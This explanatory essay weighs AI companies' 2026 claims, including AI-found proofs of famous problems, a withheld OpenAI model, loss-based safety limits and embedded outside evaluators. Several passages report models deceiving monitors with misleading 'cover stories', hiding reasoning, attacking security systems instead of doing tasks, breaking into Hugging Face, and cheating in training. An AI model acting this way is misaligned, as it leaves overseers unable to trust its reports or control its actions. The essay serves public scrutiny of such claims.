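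A checked proof may also be impossible to follow. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the outside effort to understand its refutation of the hypothesis, and he recruited the two people who had proposed the hypothesis. They signed no confidentiality agreement and took no payment, according to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). One of them found the first version of the proof "completely unreadable", so the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

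The lack of a Lean proof is only weak evidence against a result. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, describes a step that is very complicated to formalise, though it was so obvious that he left it out of an earlier proof. The step is that a computer can do some simple operations on strings of bits quickly.

Published proofs don't show how often a model failed. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. Selective publication does less harm here than with test scores, because a proof remains valid however many other attempts failed. But anyone estimating a model's chance of solving the next problem needs to know how many attempts failed.

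*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) begins with Claude's failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis. While trying, Claude improved a related result, which two outside experts examined. A company's successes are easier to interpret when it also reports failures like this one.

### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

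∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force. The condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. Its official version consists of four statements, and proving any one solves the problem.

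| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Endless in all directions | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| B | A pattern that repeats | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | Endless in all directions | Smooth | The flow can break down |
| D | A pattern that repeats | Smooth | The flow can break down |

OpenAI proved C and D and announced the result on September 8 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Next Web reports that the company first described the result on a press call, before publishing the proof. Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for it until the Lean files were public.

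The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Anyone can choose an incompressible flow that speeds up without limit, put it into the equation and solve for the force f, but the force will usually become infinite too. OpenAI's agents found a flow whose acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches longer and thinner while its total energy stays finite.

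Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, developed the approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combine infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into a single flow that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the force was not smooth. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used several companies' AI models to get a smooth force, and had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations by August 22.

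On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a Navier–Stokes flow can blow up with no outside force. Terence Tao (2026) describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. This result is stronger than OpenAI's because zero is the simplest smooth force.

### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI says it began work on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

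OpenAI's staff made some important choices during the work. They gave different official statements to different groups of agents. When some of the agents solved an Euler problem, the staff moved others over from the remaining Millennium problems and showed them the solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The model found the proof, but it had more help than if the staff had given it the problem and waited. The Lean file doesn't show how much help the model had, so outsiders depend on OpenAI's account.

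Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge had used a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI agrees that it started on the problem because of a rumour, and says it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before publication.

It is harder to tell whether the pair's use of OpenAI's products had helped to train the model. OpenAI wrote on September 8 that this was unlikely, but that it could not rule out some help from de-identified data. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that the company also says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model. Both statements can be true if only older prompts could have reached the training data, in which case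 the August breakthrough would have come too late to help.

Both teams used an outside force, which could have happened without OpenAI's agents benefiting from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's private work. Two of the four official statements allow a force, and OpenAI assigned agents to both. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included the pair's published papers. If the chance of a proof with a force were 90% with the benefit of the private work and 50% without it, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.8, so the shared method would be weak evidence that the agents had benefited. An outside auditor could get much better evidence by searching OpenAI's training data for the pair's drafts.

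OpenAI recognises Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the Euler equations with a force and says it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Credit was also an issue with the Yang–Mills problem. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* requires a solver to construct the theory rigorously in four dimensions, then show that it has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the first part. The mass gap was still open in late November.

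A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But the committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. This criticism makes the acceptance more convincing, because it shows the experts were willing to embarrass the company.

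Proper credit also matters for judging what a model can do. A model that completes a difficult argument from other people's ideas shows a different ability from one that invents them. Experts can tell the two apart by reading the earlier papers, though this takes much longer than checking the proof in Lean.

### Two proofs within four hours

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the 1970s. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, or matrix. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of a huge number of products. The minus signs allow shortcuts for calculating the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

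Anthropic's model proved that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c above zero. With logarithms to base 2, this equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)). The exponent grows with n, so the number of operations eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The permanent is therefore outside VP, the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate using a number of these operations that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n^10. It belongs to a larger class called VNP.

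OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it is slightly weaker but still enough. Neither proof settles the more famous question of whether P equals NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow writes that the result doesn't provide a technique for dealing with the full power of ordinary computation.

OpenAI's release came 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). OpenAI very probably did not start from Anthropic's paper. Its Lean proof has about 440,000 lines, so it would have had to write some 116,000 lines an hour. Claude averaged less than half that rate when it wrote 13 million lines in 11 days for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), even though it was working from a known proof. OpenAI would also have had little reason to publish a weaker bound than the one it had just read.

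But OpenAI may well have timed its release in response to Anthropic's. If each company had released its proof at a random time in the same 60 days, the chance of the two releases being less than four hours apart would have been about 1 in 180. A company with a nearly finished proof has an obvious reason to publish when a rival does. The file name of OpenAI's paper includes its release date, while the file name of one of its October papers includes a date 13 days before that paper's release. This would fit if OpenAI rushed to publish, or if it had only just finished the proof.

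Discovery dates are better evidence than release dates of whether the companies have similar abilities. Novaknown reports that both companies found their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 16. The companies may be working through similar lists of famous problems, which would make such a coincidence more likely. If they both solved the same 50 problems at random times over 60 days, there would be about a 57% chance that they solved at least one of them on the same day. The shared date is therefore only weak evidence that one company tipped off the other.

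Rumours can still bring the dates closer together. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Every call* that many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs proved correct. A company that hears a rival has solved a problem learns that the problem is within reach and worth spending millions of dollars on, even without hearing about the method. The rumour about Navier–Stokes had this effect even though it was about the wrong problem.

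In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson writes that the two VP ≠ VNP proofs look similar, from what little he understands so far. Both seem to use a difficult form of compression followed by diagonalisation, a standard technique for building something that differs from every item on a list. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs differ in some key steps.

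The models could have picked up similar ideas from the same published papers, or there may be only a few ways to solve the problem. Similar training may also have contributed, since any company can reward correct proofs using a proof checker, which is much harder to cheat than an ordinary software test. A specialist could look for unusual steps that appear in both proofs but in no earlier paper. Several such steps would make a leak more likely, though similar models might also invent the same step.

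The two proofs are strong evidence that both companies have models capable of research at this level, whatever the reasons for the timing. Pressure to match a rival can make a second company's press release weaker evidence, but a false theorem would still fail the check.

Companies could establish who found a proof first by publishing a hash of the file on the day a model finishes it, as Anthropic did for software flaws it was keeping secret. If the file included the prompts, outsiders could later see how much help the company said the model had received, but they would need the company's own logs to be sure nothing was missing.

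## Claims about models the public cannot test

Three claims from the autumn of 2026 concerned models that nobody outside the companies could run. OpenAI cancelled a release, saying the model had done badly in alignment tests. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a news site that their companies had models too unsafe to release. OpenAI also published figures suggesting that its pretraining had sped up sharply. Outsiders can't check these claims as they could a published proof, so they have to judge them largely by who made them and what the speakers stood to gain or lose.

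### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

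Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had called GPT-6 Astra the company's "most aligned model to date". The post describes a test built from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents were working on when they broke into Hugging Face. Models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1's score on the same test would show how much less aligned it is than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI could publish the score without revealing how it trained the model.

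Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 never came out and that GPT-6.2 Astra did in November, but they can't tell why GPT-6.1 wasn't released. It may have been misaligned, or it may have been disappointing in some other way, in which case safety would be a more flattering reason to give.

### Employees who spoke anonymously

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

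The unreleased models produced mathematical proofs that anyone can check, which supports the claim that they are powerful. The claim that nobody can control them is based on the sources' descriptions of internal tests.

Two dozen sources also can't show how common the worry is. If 500 people know these models well and only 5% of them think the models are too dangerous, a persistent reporter could still find 25 who do. Some of Mills' sources didn't work at the companies. Colleagues who discuss the same test results also don't provide independent evidence.

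OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Both replies fit what the sources said, but a company that only wanted to look responsible could have given the same replies.

### The fall in pretraining loss

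Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(actual next token)

Here N is the number of tokens. A lower loss is better, and another name for the same number is log-perplexity.

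On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37% chance, while the model with the lowest loss gave it 47%.

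*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Outsiders can repeat this arithmetic but not the measurements, because OpenAI hasn't released the models or the code they were tested on.

The sevenfold figure depends heavily on how slow the earlier years were. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the slow rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

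A comment on the LessWrong forum by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied the accumulated research all at once. Suppose that research was improving the loss by 0.06 a year, but none of the gains reached a released model for two years. If models released in the next six months included all two and a half years of gains, the loss would drop by 0.15 in that time, five times the true rate. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation should have to improve on it.

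Part of the flat stretch could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict. A loss of 0.90 averaged over 25 tokens becomes 1.02 averaged over 22, with no change in skill. Failing to correct for the switch would hide early progress and exaggerate the speed-up. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

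A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean a sevenfold change in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer outputs. Loss could also understate progress, because a tiny improvement close to the lowest achievable loss might reflect a large gain in ability. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, relays OpenAI's caveat that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this text.

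### Anthropic's objections to loss as a measure

OpenAI published the figures to support a proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards. Each company would promise not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but raised three objections to relying on loss.

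His first point was that loss does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning (RL). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures he used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
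| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Ivanov, an outsider, tested whether open-weight models become more capable even without a lower loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that capability among models with the same loss still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov calls it far from certain that this holds for closed models, but if it does, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

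The second objection is that companies can manipulate the number. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, however capable the model is. They still favour the proposal as a start, with auditors to look for manipulation.

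Kaplan's third worry was that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards RL, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic says it has thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that flawed ones helped trigger some recent incidents. OpenAI gave a similar account of the tasks behind its models' cheating. Because the admission reflects badly on Anthropic, it is better evidence for a shared cause than a general warning about RL would be.

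### Whether alarm is good for business

Sceptics have argued for years that AI companies profit from fear. In 2023 the Los Angeles Times ran a column by Brian Merchant headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". In November 2025, after Anthropic reported a hacking campaign that used Claude, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people who wanted "regulatory capture" were using "dubious studies so that open source models are regulated out of existence". A month earlier, David Sacks had blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Critics renewed the charge in 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and the withholding of Mythos Preview.

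Anthropic had a lot of money at stake when it went public on November 19, three days before OpenAI published its loss figures and five days before the Axios report. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. At that value, a 1% rise in the share price is worth about $17.5 billion to shareholders, slightly more than Anthropic's entire revenue in the third quarter. Even a small premium for seeming powerful would therefore far exceed the cost of publishing alarming blog posts. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in an essay that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and he said much the same when the company went public.

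A 1% fall would cost shareholders just as much, though, and investors may not like hearing that a company can't control its products. The share price doesn't show which effect is larger. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week and were about 45% above that price by December 4, but too much else was happening to attribute either movement to talk of danger.

Delays are also expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day, so losing 5% of sales for a month would cost it about $280 million. Alarm also brings political trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Companies seeking regulatory capture would want rules that they can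 meet and their rivals can't, but this bill would hit the two of them first.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so if announcing a danger reliably raised a company's value, Anthropic passed up a chance to raise its own.

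The anonymous employees' claims are harder to explain as marketing. Nobody had asked them to promote anything, and any who owned shares would lose money if alarm led to a ban. They could still have had other aims, such as winning an internal argument about whether to train the next model.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. An action is a costly signal when someone who is bluffing would lose more by taking it than someone who isn't. That difference matters more than the total loss.

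Suppose a company gains publicity worth $50 million if people believe its new model is dangerous. Delaying the release by a month costs the company $200 million in lost sales if the model is safe and ready to sell, but only $20 million if it is unsafe, because the company would have had to withdraw and repair it anyway.

| | Model is unsafe | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Company only gives a warning | Gains $50 million | Gains $50 million |
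| Company gives a warning and delays | Gains $30 million | Loses $150 million |

A company might warn that its model is unsafe whether or not that is true, so the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1. Delaying the release is good evidence that the model is unsafe, because a company with a safe and capable model would not accept the lost sales. But a company whose model is safe and not very good would lose few sales by holding it back, and it might also blame safety.

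OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 over alignment, but the public cannot test the model to check. Suppose a reader initially saw a 30% chance that the model was misaligned, a 30% chance that it was merely disappointing and a 40% chance that it was fine. If OpenAI would shelve the model and cite alignment with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 1% in those cases, the reader should update to about 70%, 28% and 2%. The decision therefore nearly rules out a publicity stunt with a fine model, but there is still a fair chance that alignment was a convenient excuse for dropping a disappointing one. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem, since it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and had a replacement for GPT-6.1 by November.

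The employees risked being fired for talking, but the risk was about the same whether they described the models accurately or exaggerated, and anonymity protected their reputations if they turned out to be wrong. Their statements are therefore only moderately strong evidence. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice, and Axios lists several senior safety staff who had left OpenAI by August, but it doesn't give their reasons.

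Publishing the loss figures also had a drawback for OpenAI. Pachocki wrote that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". This drawback is greater if the figures are true, because false ones would have misled competitors. Accepting it is evidence that OpenAI wanted the debate, but not that the figures are true. A better reason to believe them is that many employees must know the real figures, and one of them could expose a fake. OpenAI won't have to give up anything under its proposal for common limits until it accepts a binding limit.

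A company gives up more when it pauses training. OpenAI held back a large RL run until August 28, and Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. Even these pauses may have had other motives. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, so pausing may also have helped the company keep staff. Accounts of Anthropic's delay also differ. Its spokesperson told Mills that delays to pretraining had allowed for more security, while Faisal attributes the six weeks to concern about AI improving itself.

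### What the law adds

Legal liability can make a company's statements more credible, because false ones could lead to large damages. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue the company over a false statement of an important fact in its registration statement, the document that offers the shares to the public, without having to prove that the company lied on purpose. If the discovery of such a statement lowered the price of Anthropic's 980 million new shares by $10 each, the damages claims could approach $9.8 billion.

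A blog post carries less legal risk. Another rule, 10b-5, covers false statements that mislead investors wherever they appear, but investors have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague boasts, so "our most aligned model to date" would be harder to sue over than a revenue figure. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing of November 2 disclosed an operating loss of $567 million and slowing growth. The company would be very unlikely to put either in a product announcement.

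Warnings gain much less credibility from appearing in a filing. The law punishes a company far more readily for hiding a risk than for overstating one, so companies protect themselves from lawsuits by listing everything that might go wrong, including dangers they think are remote.

Enforcement against false AI claims has mostly concerned products that did less than their sellers promised. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share markets, fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was 53% accurate in testing. It is harder for a consumer regulator to act against a claim that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, because no customer has bought the model based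 on that claim.

The FTC could still test some of the companies' claims through its 2026 inquiry. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These powers let the agency compare a company's promises about safeguards with its internal records, which no outside tester can do without permission. But the public may not see the comparison, because the FTC generally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case.

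### Abilities that companies keep to themselves

A company can also mislead people by saying too little. Anthropic's December chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anyone judging Anthropic by the models on sale that autumn would have underestimated the company.

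A company has especially good reason to keep quiet about a model that speeds up its own research, because rivals who learned how much it helped would know what to aim for. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It described the deleted material as information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who has no inside knowledge but strongly suspects that the full version contained loss figures like those Kaplan published a month later.

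Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, far below many estimates. Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep that efficiency quiet, but it also had a reason to publicise it, because California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses 10^26 as its threshold.

These examples are evidence against the theory that companies advertise their power whenever they can. Anthropic could have shown the August and September models' scores before its share sale, but it published the chart two weeks afterwards. Legal limits on what a company may say around a share sale might explain some of the delay, but they don't explain the redactions.

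### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could check much more if they worked inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. In September, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions.

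OpenAI signed up four groups in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, the kind that GPT-6.1 reportedly failed.

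Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the groups chosen but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo had also complained, saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent its team from reaching a definite finding.

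A clean result is stronger evidence when evaluators have more access. Suppose a model tries to undermine its developers in one of every 10,000 internal runs. Evaluators who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no attempts. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, they would need to read about 30,000 runs.

Testing each of the autumn's claims requires a different kind of access. To test the claim about GPT-6.1, evaluators could run the saved model alongside GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on tasks that OpenAI hadn't chosen. To test the employees' warnings, they could read the internal test records and anonymously survey everyone who works with the models to find out whether, for example, 5% or 80% agree with the two dozen who gave the warnings.

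The loss figures would take more work. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test texts for all the companies. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the tokenizer problem. Evaluators would also have to search the training data to make sure it didn't contain the test texts.

Evaluators also need the right to publish their findings and disclose what they weren't allowed to see. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo finds no problems, readers will be able to tell whether it could have found any under those conditions.
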